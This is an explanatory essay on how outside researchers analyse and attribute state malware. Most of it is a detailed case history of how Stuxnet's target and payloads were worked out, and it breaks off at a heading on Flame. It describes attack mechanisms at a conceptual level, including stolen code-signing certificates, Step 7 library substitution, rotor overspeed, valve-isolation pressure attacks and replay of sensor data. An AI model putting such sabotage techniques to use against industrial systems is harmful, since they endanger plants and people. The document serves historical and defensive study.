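# What private researchers' analysis of state malware reveals, and whether it can set a standard for AI hacking

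## Who analyses state malware in public, and how?

State malware is malicious software that, according to public evidence, a government built, commissioned or used. Governments seldom acknowledge it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from outside analysts without access to classified information, who obtain a copy, take it apart and publish what they find. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. One of the latest is fast16, which nobody had explained in public until 2026.

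Deciding who built or used such software, which analysts call attribution, is a separate job from working out what it does, and usually a much less certain one. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) sets out to replace the common view of attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve.

### The people who do the work

Companies do most of the public analysis of state malware. Rid and Buchanan took nearly all their examples from company reports, which they rated as more useful and detailed than anything governments had published. Companies still publish such reports. *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, a Trend Micro report by Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord, has a chapter on the victims of state-aligned groups, industry by industry. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is the industry's term for an organised group that keeps returning to the same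 kind of target.) Antivirus firms such as Kaspersky, Symantec and Trend Micro have an advantage because their products already run on many machines, some of which a state will eventually attack. Other firms, including Mandiant and CrowdStrike, learn about attacks from victims who hire them after a break-in.

When malware targets an industrial plant, antivirus researchers need help from industrial-control consultants, who understand the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs machines such as centrifuges. Rid and Buchanan describe a division of labour in which antivirus researchers may study how the malware installs itself, while control engineers study the payload, the part that does the intended job.

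University laboratories and independent researchers make up the rest. CrySyS Lab, a university group in Budapest, discovered Duqu, a spying tool related to Stuxnet, in 2011. Independent researchers have no customers' systems to monitor and mostly work from copies of malware that others have shared. Few of these people trained as spies, but their work has become more like spying. *The ethics and perils of APT research* (Guerrero-Saade, 2016) describes researchers and top-tier firms as having taken on the role of intelligence brokers.

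### From a recovered file to a published report

Analysis starts with a sample, a recovered copy of a malicious file. A customer may ask for help with a faulty computer, or a security product may flag a file and report it to the vendor. Analysts call the data from such reports telemetry. They also find samples on attackers' staging servers and in shared repositories. The largest repository is VirusTotal, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus engines check it. Paying subscribers can search and download the uploads. A state's tool can therefore be in the collection for years before anyone recognises it. This is one source of the discovery lag, the time between a tool's first known use or creation and its first public analysis.

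What an analyst can learn from a sample depends on how they obtained it. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016), written by two Kaspersky researchers, describes the blind spots in their own field. A firm with software on the victim's machine sees the malicious file but may see no network traffic, while an internet provider sees the traffic and the victims but no file. Many state tools also arrive in pieces. An implant, which is malware that stays on a machine to spy or load further tools, may fetch its most interesting module only for a few chosen victims, so a firm can easily have the implant without ever seeing the module.

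Once the analyst has a sample, the next step is reverse engineering, which means working out what compiled software does without access to its source code. Static analysis does this without running the program. A disassembler translates the raw bytes into the processor's elementary instructions. A decompiler reconstructs something that resembles the original programming language, but it cannot recover the programmer's comments or most names. Ghidra, a popular free tool that does both, comes from the US National Security Agency, which released it in 2019. The analyst reads the output, gives each function a provisional name as its purpose becomes clear, and follows how data moves between functions. Malware developers make this slow work slower by encrypting parts of the file. If the decryption key depends on details of the intended victim's machine, an analyst who lacks those details may never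 be able to decrypt those parts.

In dynamic analysis, researchers run the malware and watch what it does. They usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records every file the program changes and every connection it attempts. Code that looks scrambled on disk often unpacks itself in memory when it runs, so an hour of running it can save days of reading. A sandbox is not enough for malware that attacks industrial equipment. Analysts may need the same model of programmable logic controller (PLC) as the target, configured the same way, before the payload does anything. A run in which nothing happens is weak evidence that the program is harmless, since it may have been waiting for a date, a particular machine or the absence of an observer.

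Attackers can also interfere with the experiment. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe researchers who ran samples from the group Cloud Atlas, hoping that its servers would send the next stage of the malware. Several times they instead received an unrelated implant with features that analysts associate with Chinese groups. The operators had apparently recognised the researchers' machines in their logs and sent a decoy.

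Analysts next look for related code by writing search rules for distinctive byte sequences and running them across old malware collections. In one case Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe, a group had locked its payloads behind a password to defeat sandboxes, then used the same password for two malware families that nobody had connected. Some of this sorting can be automated. Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats Attribution*, built a machine-learning system that groups both programs and malicious documents by likely origin.

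Analysts also look beyond the malware file to the command servers, which attackers use to send orders and collect stolen data. They collect domain names, registration details and network addresses, and look for any that have appeared before, because even well-funded groups reuse them. Sometimes they gain control of a domain and point it at their own machine, called a sinkhole, so that infected computers connect to it instead. Kaspersky combined sinkholes with its telemetry to find victims of a group called Wild Neutron in more than 11 countries. Occasionally an operator forgets to switch on the anonymising service before logging in, and the server records the operator's real network address.

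The analysts then publish their findings, normally in a company report that includes digital fingerprints of the files, so that others can find the same samples and repeat the work. Formal peer review is rare. Rivals, conference audiences and specialists in the parts the first team did not understand check the work instead. Rid and Buchanan think publication improves the analysis, citing Stuxnet, where companies and research institutes each studied a different aspect of the code in public. This checking requires public evidence, but firms increasingly reserve details for paying customers, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade concede that qualified outsiders then cannot verify the product. They also concede that attribution claims bring free publicity, and that some start-ups have made absurd claims to get it.

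Publishing also has a drawback for the analysts. Because attackers read the reports, analysts often lose sight of an operation after they publish, at least in the form they knew. Kaspersky exposed a spying campaign called Careto in February 2014, and its researchers told Rid and Buchanan that the operators dismantled it within an hour. After Mandiant's 2013 report on a Chinese military unit, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal levels for nearly 160.

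### The clues to a maker, and how each can mislead

Windows programs include a field for the date and time they were compiled, or turned from source code into a finished program. With enough samples, an analyst can check whether these times fit a working day in a particular time zone. CrowdStrike placed one campaign in Russia partly because most of its compile times fell within Russian office hours. But anyone can edit the field, and a time zone covers many countries. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns easy to fake, though investigators widely use them as corroboration.

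A debug path, which a compiler may leave in the finished file, is a more personal clue. It names the folder where the programmer kept the project, and sometimes includes a username or an internal code name. In Careto the path contained *pruebas*, Spanish for "tests". A careful attacker would also plant this sort of clue. The Cloud Atlas implants contained Arabic text in the BlackBerry version, Hindi characters in the Android version and the name "JohnClerk" in a project path in the iPhone version. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could not say whether the attackers had put these there to confuse people or had borrowed code from several places.

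Reused code is stronger evidence because it is harder to obtain. Symantec concluded that Duqu's creators must have had Stuxnet's source code, not just a copy of the finished program, and few people could have had that. The same reasoning can expose a planted clue. A later version, Duqu 2.0, contained the string "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of a Chinese officer whom the United States had indicted in 2014. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade dismissed the clue as ridiculous, since the officer's group would have needed the original Duqu source code.

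Still, shared code proves only access to the code. Developers change employers, source code leaks, and FireEye, another security firm, has described suppliers that provide several groups with the same software. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017), in *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, raise the worse possibility that attackers break into each other's operations and use each other's tools. Something similar happened in November 2012, when operators of Turla, a group that most researchers place in Russia, noticed that a European victim had called in investigators. The operators installed a rare piece of Chinese malware, removed their own and left. The investigators then spent many hours following the false lead.

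Cryptographic details are weaker evidence of a link between two tools than they appear. An analyst can identify a standard cipher in a program by the fixed numbers from its published specification, but anybody can use that cipher. To link two tools, the analyst needs an oddity, such as the same secret key in both or an unusual way of coding the same arithmetic, and even an oddity may come from a common library or the compiler. Attackers can also reuse cryptographic material to mislead analysts. A clumsy spying campaign against Peruvian institutions in 2015 signed its files with the same stolen Realtek certificate that Stuxnet had used. The certificate had expired in 2010, so the signature no longer helped the files pass any security check, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no purpose for it other than shifting blame.

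The list of victims is probably the hardest clue to an attacker's identity to forge, because an attacker who wants particular secrets has to go where they are. But a dozen intelligence services may be interested in the same foreign ministry, and a group for hire has no consistent interests to infer from its victims. Wild Neutron, for example, targeted law firms, Bitcoin companies, property businesses and a jihadist forum. A security firm also finds victims mainly where it has customers, so a lack of recorded victims in a country may only mean that the firm has few customers there.

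### Attribution as a matter of degree

Because no single clue settles who carried out an intrusion, analysts weigh several, any of which could be false, and reach a judgement with a degree of confidence attached. Rid and Buchanan divide the work into three layers: technical (how the intrusion worked), operational (what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could mount it) and strategic (who was responsible and why). Confidence tends to fall from the technical layer to the strategic one, because forensic traces can show how the intruders got in, but working out their motive requires competing hypotheses and some knowledge of politics. Rid and Buchanan therefore urge analysts to use the graded wording of intelligence estimates ("likely", "almost certainly") and to admit what they do not know.

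A 2014 CrowdStrike investigation is an example of strong public evidence. A researcher started with an intruder's nickname and used registration data to match it to a named person. The researcher then found that person's online photo albums and used buildings and military hats in the pictures to locate the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Each link is open to doubt, but the links come from different kinds of sources and agree with each other.

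States can draw on far more evidence than private researchers. When intruders stole data from the Pentagon and NASA in the late 1990s, a case known as Moonlight Maze, American investigators combined the forensic traces with intercepted communications and human informants. They also checked overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, and a Carnegie Endowment interview (2017) narrows this to very few states. That may have changed, as Egloff finds in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution, often with help from private firms.

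The public evidence is biased in a way that matters for any estimate of operators' skill. The most convincing public evidence that Rid and Buchanan examined came mostly from operators who made a mistake or didn't consider what traces a method would leave. They add that adversaries reliably make mistakes. Even so, the public record should contain the most evidence about careless operators and the least about the most careful ones, whose skill one would most like to measure.

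### What one might want to know about a state attacker

"How good are they?" bundles together questions that need quite different evidence.

Outsiders are best placed to answer the question of what a tool does. The instructions are in the file, a second laboratory can check the first one's reading, and the attacker's identity hardly matters. Grooten (2016), introducing *Wave your false flags!*, a paper presented at the Virus Bulletin conference, likewise wrote that for technical analysis it does not matter which country's group was responsible.

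Analysts infer what the tool cost to make from its complexity, the number of zero-days it uses (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix), and what its developers must have had for testing. Rid and Buchanan reason that Stuxnet's developers needed centrifuges of the Iranian type to test it on, which rules out nearly everyone except a few governments. That is a good argument about the minimum resources needed, but it doesn't establish a budget or headcount.

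The malware file contains even less evidence of how the attackers ran the operation. To learn who chose the targets, how the attackers got the malware in, and what they did when something went wrong, an analyst needs server logs, access to a victim's network while the intruders are active, or an insider's account.

A state's current capability is the hardest thing to establish. Elite state capability, meaning what the best-resourced state hacking organisations can do, includes staff, intelligence, testing and operations as well as code. If the attribution is right, a recovered tool gives a lower bound on what the state could do when it built the tool. The sample doesn't show how much more the state could do then, or can do now.

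AI developers and government institutes now test how well AI systems can hack, often using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Elite state hackers are an obvious standard of comparison. However, the public record of state malware includes only the tools that somebody happened to find, so it is unclear whether it can supply that standard.

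## How did outsiders work out what Stuxnet was for?

When outsiders first examined Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, they could tell that it was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, but not that it targeted the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. They took about three years to establish that in detail. The antivirus analysts and control engineers who shared the work knew little about uranium enrichment, and the people who tracked Iran's centrifuges did not analyze malware. Each group made some progress, then got stuck until another group published something useful.

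### A Windows worm that looked for Siemens software

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported malware that spread on USB sticks. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files, and Microsoft had no fix. Its drivers, which are programs that run deep inside Windows, carried a valid digital signature from the chip company Realtek, so Windows trusted them. Verisign revoked that certificate on 16 July. The next day ESET, another antivirus company, found a driver with a signature from a second company, JMicron. On 19 July Siemens said it was investigating reports of infections on computers running its plant-monitoring software. Those reports suggested an industrial target.

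The main account of the Windows side is Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, which Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien first published in September 2010 and revised until February 2011. They counted four zero-days. One was the shortcut flaw, one let the worm cross a local network through the Windows print service, and two gave it full control of a machine it had already reached. But a security magazine, *Hakin9*, had described the print flaw in April 2009, and a program that Symantec classed as a variant of the Zlob trojan had used the shortcut flaw in November 2008. So we can't tell from the number of zero-days how many the worm's makers discovered themselves. The premises of the two companies whose certificates were stolen are close together, so Symantec guessed that somebody might have walked in and taken them.

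Symantec worked out where Stuxnet had spread by monitoring traffic to the worm's command servers, starting on 20 July. By 29 September it had counted roughly 100,000 infected machines, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. The count was incomplete because it covered only computers that could reach the internet, and because Iran stopped appearing among new infections on 22 August, most likely because the country had blocked the connections.

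The samples gave better evidence, because each copy of Stuxnet logged which machines it and its ancestors had infected, and when. An analyst with enough copies could draw a family tree. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, which took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case the first infection came only 12 hours after the attackers compiled the worm. The tree is less complete than it looks, since almost all the samples came from the 2010 versions, but it is hard to explain except by deliberate seeding in Iran.

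The analysts still did not know what the worm was supposed to do once it arrived. They found the answer in what it did to Step 7, the Siemens program engineers use to write code for a PLC and load it. Step 7 communicates with the controller through a library file. Stuxnet replaced that file with its own version, which added malicious blocks whenever an engineer loaded code and returned a clean copy whenever one read the code back to check it. Symantec published this finding on 6 August.

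O Murchu (2010) reported in *Stuxnet*, a set of conference slides from September, that Symantec had translated all of the controller code, at least 70 blocks, into readable form but was unsure of its effects in the real world. This problem is common to industrial malware because a PLC program reads numbered inputs and sets numbered outputs. Without a plan of the plant, an analyst can see that the code switches an output off but can't tell whether a pump, a valve or a warning light is connected to it.

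### Bushehr or Natanz?

Ralph Langner, a German consultant on industrial control systems, worked on the code alongside two colleagues, Ralf Rosen and Andreas Timm. On 16 September they announced that Stuxnet was directed sabotage that had required insider knowledge. Control Global's *Another Stuxnet release from Ralph Langner* (2010) reproduces the press release, in which Langner assumed that the target could be a nuclear power plant. The sabotage claim was well grounded, because the payload checked for one particular configuration and left everything else alone.

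Langner suggested, on thin evidence, that the target was Bushehr, Iran's power reactor. Most of the infections were in Iran, and Bushehr was having technical trouble. He also said that people there did not seem very worried about computer security, a remark quoted in SC Media's *Leading Stuxnet theory points toward sabotage and SCADA inside players*. By 24 September, the Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm mystery* had reported his theory alongside that of a second German analyst, who thought the worm's internal structure better fitted the centrifuge plant at Natanz. Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, complained that nothing in the technical evidence pointed to Bushehr and traced the idea to Langner, who had himself called it highly speculative.

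On his firm's website, Langner dates the finding that Stuxnet was an attack on the Iranian nuclear programme to 16 September 2010. His press release that day was more tentative, and he had the wrong plant in mind. He deserves credit for saying early and publicly that Stuxnet was sabotage, but identifying Natanz as the target came later and required other people's data.

In his September slides, O Murchu had mentioned that the worm searched the controller's configuration for the values 7050h and 9500h, and that it needed about 33 of them before it would act. On 12 November Symantec announced that these values identified frequency converters, devices that set the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its current. They were Profibus identification numbers, which a trade body assigns to every type of device made for Profibus, a standard network that connects controllers to field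 equipment. Vacon, in Finland, made one of the two types of converter, and Fararo Paya, in Tehran, made the other.

The link to an obscure Iranian supplier greatly narrowed the possible targets. Enrichment centrifuges need this sort of drive, but so do many other machines. Five days later, Albright and Stricker (2010) wrote in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that the finding did not yet show that the worm was aimed at Iran's centrifuges. They worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that follows nuclear programmes, and the institute supplied the rest of the argument the following month.

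### The attack on rotor speed

Natanz used the IR-1, an old centrifuge design whose rotor is a tall, thin metal tube. The rotor spins uranium hexafluoride gas at over a thousand turns a second, which slightly separates the lighter uranium that reactors and bombs need from the heavier kind. One centrifuge achieves very little, so Iran piped 164 of them together in a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next.

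Symantec's analysts worked out step by step what the payload for the S7-315, a fairly small Siemens controller, does. The worm first checks that the controller has the right Profibus card and at least 33 converters of the two makes. It then picks one of two nearly identical versions of the attack, depending on which make is more common. Once installed, the code intercepts messages from up to 186 converters and looks for motors running between 807 and 1210 hertz (Hz, turns per second). It counts these messages, at most 60 a minute. The counter starts at 1,187,136 and has to reach 2,299,104, which takes just under 13 days of normal running.

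Two hours after that, the code raises the maximum frequency to 1410 Hz for 15 minutes, then lets normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it sets the motors' frequency to 2 Hz and then back up to 1064 Hz, over 50 minutes. After another 27 days, it starts again with 1410 Hz. While the attack runs, the plant's own control program is suspended, including a routine that might have shut things down safely. A component on the Windows side signals all the infected controllers under it to begin together.

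The two main accounts disagree about how the operators failed to notice the attack. Symantec wrote that Stuxnet recorded the converters' normal frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software during the attack. Langner's final report, *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), calls this the most common technical misconception about the worm. On his reading, the 315 attack contains no recording. The monitoring software reads the speed from the controller's memory, and nothing updates that memory while the legitimate program is suspended, so the screen keeps showing the last normal speed. Because a centrifuge normally runs at constant speed, the frozen number looks right. He considers the method crude because an engineer with diagnostic software would eventually have seen that control code had stopped for up to an hour, and someone in the hall without ear protection might have heard the rotors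 slow down.

### Matching the code to the plant

Unlike Symantec and Langner, the think tank had years of notes on Iranian centrifuges. In December, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) compared those notes with the frequencies Stuxnet commanded.

The attack returns the motors to 1064 Hz, which turned out to be the IR-1's nominal speed. An official from a government that followed the programme closely had given the institute that figure in an interview in mid-2008, two years before Stuxnet was discovered. (A source close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, whose inspectors visit the plant, put it at 1065.) The match is strong evidence because nobody could have adjusted the official's figure to fit the code.

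The 1410 Hz command also made sense, because it would have taken the rotor to the edge of breaking. The wall of a spinning tube moves at a speed of π times the tube's diameter times its frequency of rotation. The institute gives the nominal speed as 334 metres per second at 1065 Hz, which implies a tube about 10 centimetres across. At 1410 Hz, the wall would move at about 443 metres per second, and the IR-1's aluminium tubes can withstand about 440 to 450. Stress in the wall grows with the square of the speed, so the command would have raised it by roughly three-quarters.

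Albright and colleagues acknowledged that they could not confirm that Natanz used converters from Vacon or Fararo Paya, which left a gap in the argument. Officials close to the IAEA said the agency did not know which converters the plant had either, because Iran had never declared them. If Natanz was the target, the attackers had information about its equipment that the inspectors lacked.

Langner found the next match in the institute's report. Stuxnet carried a second, much bigger payload for the S7-417, a top-of-the-range Siemens controller. On 13 November he still listed two possible targets for it, a controller for the centrifuges and the steam turbine at Bushehr. In a post from the end of December, he describes noticing the number 164 while reading the report for the third or fourth time. A cascade has 164 centrifuges, and the 417 code worked on an array of 164 by 6 entries.

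Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) notes that six cascades make 984 centrifuges, very near the "about 1,000" that the institute believed Iran had replaced. This observation was correct and important. Langner also bet that the damaged machines were all attached to one infected 417, which was probably wrong, since the 417 payload in the versions then circulating turned out not to run. Six is also a common number, so a match can be coincidental. The drive controllers each had six Profibus networks too, for wiring reasons unrelated to the six cascades.

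By the end of January Langner had published a far more specific match. The 417 code divided the 164 entries into 15 groups of unequal size, which corresponded to the 15 stages of an IR-1 cascade at Natanz. The table gives the group sizes as Symantec later printed them, with the number of centrifuges the payload attacks in each stage.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Total |
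|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 164 |
| Attacked | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 110 |

One shared number could be a coincidence. Fifteen in the right order could not, and after this there was no serious case for Bushehr.

### A quarrel over a payload that did not run

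Symantec had known about the 417 code from early on. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*, from February 2011, explains that the firm had not documented the code's behaviour because the code was disabled, and did so only when "recent renewed interest" made it worthwhile. In Symantec's samples, the Windows component lacked the function that should have built DB8061, a block of data specifying what to attack. Without that function, the installation routine failed halfway and the controller never ran the malicious code. Symantec also found unimplemented cases and leftover test code, and concluded that the payload looked unfinished.

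One of Langner's two objections was about credit. He listed four findings about the 417 code, including the replay of fake sensor data and the link with centrifuges, and gave the date between November and January on which he had published each. He noted that Symantec had "verified" all four on 11 February without mentioning him. The dates come from Langner himself, but Symantec's phrase about renewed interest does suggest that somebody else had aroused it. Without the reference, a reader of the dossier can't tell whether two teams reached the result separately, which would be stronger evidence, or one followed the other.

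His other objection was technical. He thought it implausible that the makers had deliberately disabled some 12,000 lines of their best work. The missing data block might belong to the plant's own software, and the bugs he had found looked too minor to stop the attack. In his laboratory, the worm also searched controllers for a related block, which would be pointless if the 417 code had never been loaded anywhere. He claimed only that nobody knew whether the code had run at Natanz.

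The matter was settled in February 2013, when McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues reported in *Stuxnet 0.5 The Missing Link* that they had found an earlier version with the 417 attack complete. Someone had submitted it to a public scanning service in November 2007, but it had gone unrecognised for over five years. It contained the function missing from the later versions (known together as Stuxnet 1.x), which built the data block DB8061. Symantec had correctly concluded that the code in those later versions could not run, but the code was left over from an attack that had once worked, not unfinished as Symantec had thought. Langner was right that it was a serious weapon, though he had been mistaken about where the data block came from. In his 2013 report he accepts that the later versions no longer executed the attack code.

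The old version, Stuxnet 0.5, also confirmed that the target was Natanz. Before acting, it reads the labels that the plant's engineers gave their valves and sensors. For example, a valve on centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21 would be labelled PV-A21-8-160. The worm accepts only modules A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades per module and 15 stages per cascade. Published descriptions of Natanz mentioned modules A24, A26 and A28, with 18 cascades each.

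The analysis of Stuxnet 0.5 also pushed back the worm's known history. Someone had registered its command servers in November 2005, using an invented advertising agency as a front. The compile dates in Stuxnet 0.5, mostly from around 2001, were evidently unreliable. This version used no Windows zero-days and spread only inside Step 7 project files. Parts of it came from the same code base as Flame, a spying tool, but later versions were based mainly on a different one, and McDonald and colleagues inferred that different developers had been involved.

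### The attack on the valves

Natanz could run its fragile centrifuges only because of a protection system. Every centrifuge had three fast valves, one each on the pipes for feed, enriched product and waste. When a sensor detected a rotor starting to vibrate, the system shut the valves to isolate that centrifuge, and the rest of the cascade kept running. According to Langner's final report, this was an Iranian workaround for unreliable centrifuges, but isolating several in one stage raised the gas pressure in the others. The engineers therefore added an exhaust valve to each stage to release the excess gas. The 417 controllers ran this protection system, and the payload used it to attack the plant.

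McDonald and colleagues describe a program with eight states. In the first, the worm waits about a month for the plant to run steadily. At least one cascade must have been running for more than 35 days, or all the cascades for a combined total of more than 297 days, and pressures must be normal. By then the worm has rated the cascades in the module and chosen six. It next takes 21 snapshots of the sensor readings, one second apart. It then replays those 21 seconds to the control system over and over, so that the operators' screens show a healthy plant while it shuts the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade. It isolates every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages but leaves the feed stage, number 10, entirely open, so gas keeps entering and has few ways out.

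Symantec also found that the code blocks operators from changing valves during the attack. It waits until pressure near the feed stage reaches five times the normal level or about two hours have passed. It then opens nearly all of a set of 25 auxiliary valves, holds everything in place for some minutes more, and returns to waiting.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) works out what raising the gas pressure to five times normal would do to an IR-1 centrifuge. Gas at the rotor wall is normally at perhaps 20 to 30 torr, so five times that is 100 to 150 torr, and uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr at the temperature there. Solid material on the wall would unbalance the rotor or overload it. With 110 centrifuges isolated, 54 would stay connected, and if the 24 in the feed stage survived, an attack could destroy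 up to 30, or 18 per cent of the cascade. Opening the auxiliary valves at the end probably drained the gas into a tank. The institute said it did not know whether the code also closed the main outlet valves, which would affect how fast the pressure rose.

In Langner's version, the attackers also disabled the exhaust valves that would have relieved the pressure. Separate small controllers operated these valves, and he believes the attackers altered the controllers' calibration so that any reading, however high, looked normal and the valves never opened, though he concedes some uncertainty about this. He got much of his knowledge of the plant from Iranian television and from press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit that show readable control-room screens. In one photograph, two grey dots in a field of green represent centrifuges that the protection system has isolated.

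The discovery of version 0.5 showed that Langner had the order of the two attacks wrong. He had first assumed that they ran together, then that the simple one came before the elaborate one. The makers had actually started with an intricate, well-hidden attack and moved to a cruder, noisier one. His 2013 report explains this by a change of command. In his account, the first team were control-system specialists who could get files into the plant by hand. By 2009 they had lost that access, and people with a stock of zero-days took over. He hints that this second group was based mainly in Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. Anyone can check the change in the code, and the change of personnel is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the code supports the Maryland location.

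### What the insiders confirmed

In June 2012 David Sanger described the operation in *The New York Times* and in his book *Confront and Conceal*, based on interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, most of whom stayed anonymous. He reported that the United States and Israel had run it together under the code name Olympic Games, that it began under President Bush and continued under President Obama, and that it targeted the centrifuges at Natanz. He also described how the malware recorded normal operation and showed it to the control room during an attack.

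Sanger's account agrees with the forensic work on the technical points, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because his sources could have read Symantec's and Langner's analyses by 2012. The details that outsiders had inferred and could not have checked are more telling. At the end of 2010 Langner wrote that the attackers presumably had a mock-up of the plant for testing. By 2013 he was more certain, and argued that the tests must have used a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, because an empty centrifuge responds quite differently to changes in speed and pressure. Officials told Sanger that American laboratories had built replicas from centrifuges of the same Pakistani design, which Libya had surrendered in 2003, and had destroyed some of them in tests. One official described the wreckage of a centrifuge spread out on a table in the White House. Outside analysis did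 well to identify the kind of test, though the files could not have revealed Libya's connection or the White House display.

The forensic evidence also contradicts the insiders' account of how Stuxnet escaped from Natanz. Sanger's sources told him that a programming error let it out in 2010, after an engineer connected his laptop to the centrifuge controllers and later to the internet. Langner says this is impossible, because an infected controller holds only the payload and none of the code that spreads the worm to a laptop. He also found no code for attacking random internet addresses. The worm spread through shared networks and USB sticks, and contractors with several clients could have carried it around the world. Symantec's family tree supports him, since it traces the infections back to organisations where the attackers had released the worm deliberately. The officials may have believed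 their story, or may have preferred to describe the spread as an accident rather than a result of the worm's design.

Stuxnet's code reveals least about how the malware first got into Natanz. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and Yahoo News reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence, at the request of the CIA and Mossad, had recruited an Iranian engineer who gathered information about the site and helped bring the malware in. In January 2024 *de Volkskrant* named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman working for a company in Dubai, and reported that the malware had arrived with water pumps.

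Parts of this fit the forensic record well. Stuxnet 0.5 could only travel in a Step 7 project file, so somebody had to carry it, and the date of 2007 is right. Langner had already inferred from the sudden appearance of self-spreading code in 2009 that the attackers had lost their carrier. According to *de Volkskrant*, van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident early that year. But the two reports differ on the agent's nationality, and Stuxnet could not have run on a pump alone, because it needs a Windows computer with Siemens software. If pumps were involved, an engineering laptop or a set of project files must have come with them. Analysts can check some details of a story like this against the code, but they could never have identified van Sabben from it.

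### How much damage did it do?

Outsiders have never agreed on this, and insiders haven't settled it. The argument is based mostly on the IAEA's quarterly reports, which include centrifuge counts but no explanation of what had happened to the machines.

Albright and colleagues based their case on module A26, which held 18 cascades. The number enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to ten in August and six in November. The February 2010 report showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. From this and other information, they concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692, in late 2009 or early 2010. The timing fits the June 2009 version of Stuxnet. It also fits a November 2010 statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that Westerners had sent a virus to the nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". Ahmadinejad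 admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

They acknowledged other explanations and reasons for doubt. Up to 10 per cent of IR-1 centrifuges break each year without sabotage. The ones in A26 might have come from a bad batch, although that would not explain why they ran for so long before failing. The attack might also have been weaker than the commanded speeds suggest. Fifteen minutes may be too short for a rotor to reach 1410 Hz, and the 50-minute slowdown might reduce its speed by less than 200 Hz. Iran's output of enriched uranium also rose during the months in question.

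By February 2011 the institute was making a stronger claim about the attack's effect. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) summarises an updated report in which the institute called the effect significant but accepted that the attack had not stopped Iran from stockpiling uranium. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) later found that output had grown to about 150 kilograms a month, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve it. This may have been because of lingering damage from the attack, or just because a poor centrifuge was getting older.

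Evidence for the earlier valve attack is even weaker. The institute noted in 2013 that up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase, but added that incompetent operation could explain this. The figure is close to the 18 per cent maximum that the institute calculated for the attack, but that maximum was for one cascade in a single attack, so I would give the similarity little weight.

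Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, made the fullest case for doubt in a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article, *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* She argued that the evidence for serious damage was circumstantial and inconclusive, that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying it, and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then repair. Her point about growth is sound, but it doesn't establish what Iran would have produced without the worm, and neither side can establish that.

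Langner thought Stuxnet's makers wanted rotors to wear out early and engineers to lose faith in their own plant, rather than wholesale destruction. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve, so breaking them all at once would have caused little delay and revealed the attack. The code supports the claim about early wear, because the valve attack monitors pressure closely and stops when it rises too far. Langner estimates that the attack caused a two-year delay, but this fits poorly with his own statement that the actual outcome is unclear and that the problems of 2009 could have had a different cause.

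The officials Sanger interviewed claimed that Stuxnet had put nearly 1,000 centrifuges temporarily out of action. He was also told that when a few machines failed, the Iranians would sometimes shut down a whole stand of 164 to look for sabotage. If so, the IAEA's counts mix broken centrifuges with working ones that engineers had switched off, which complicates every estimate of the damage. Iran's maintenance logs could separate the two, but Iran has not published them.

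## How much of Flame's secret cryptographic attack could be rebuilt?

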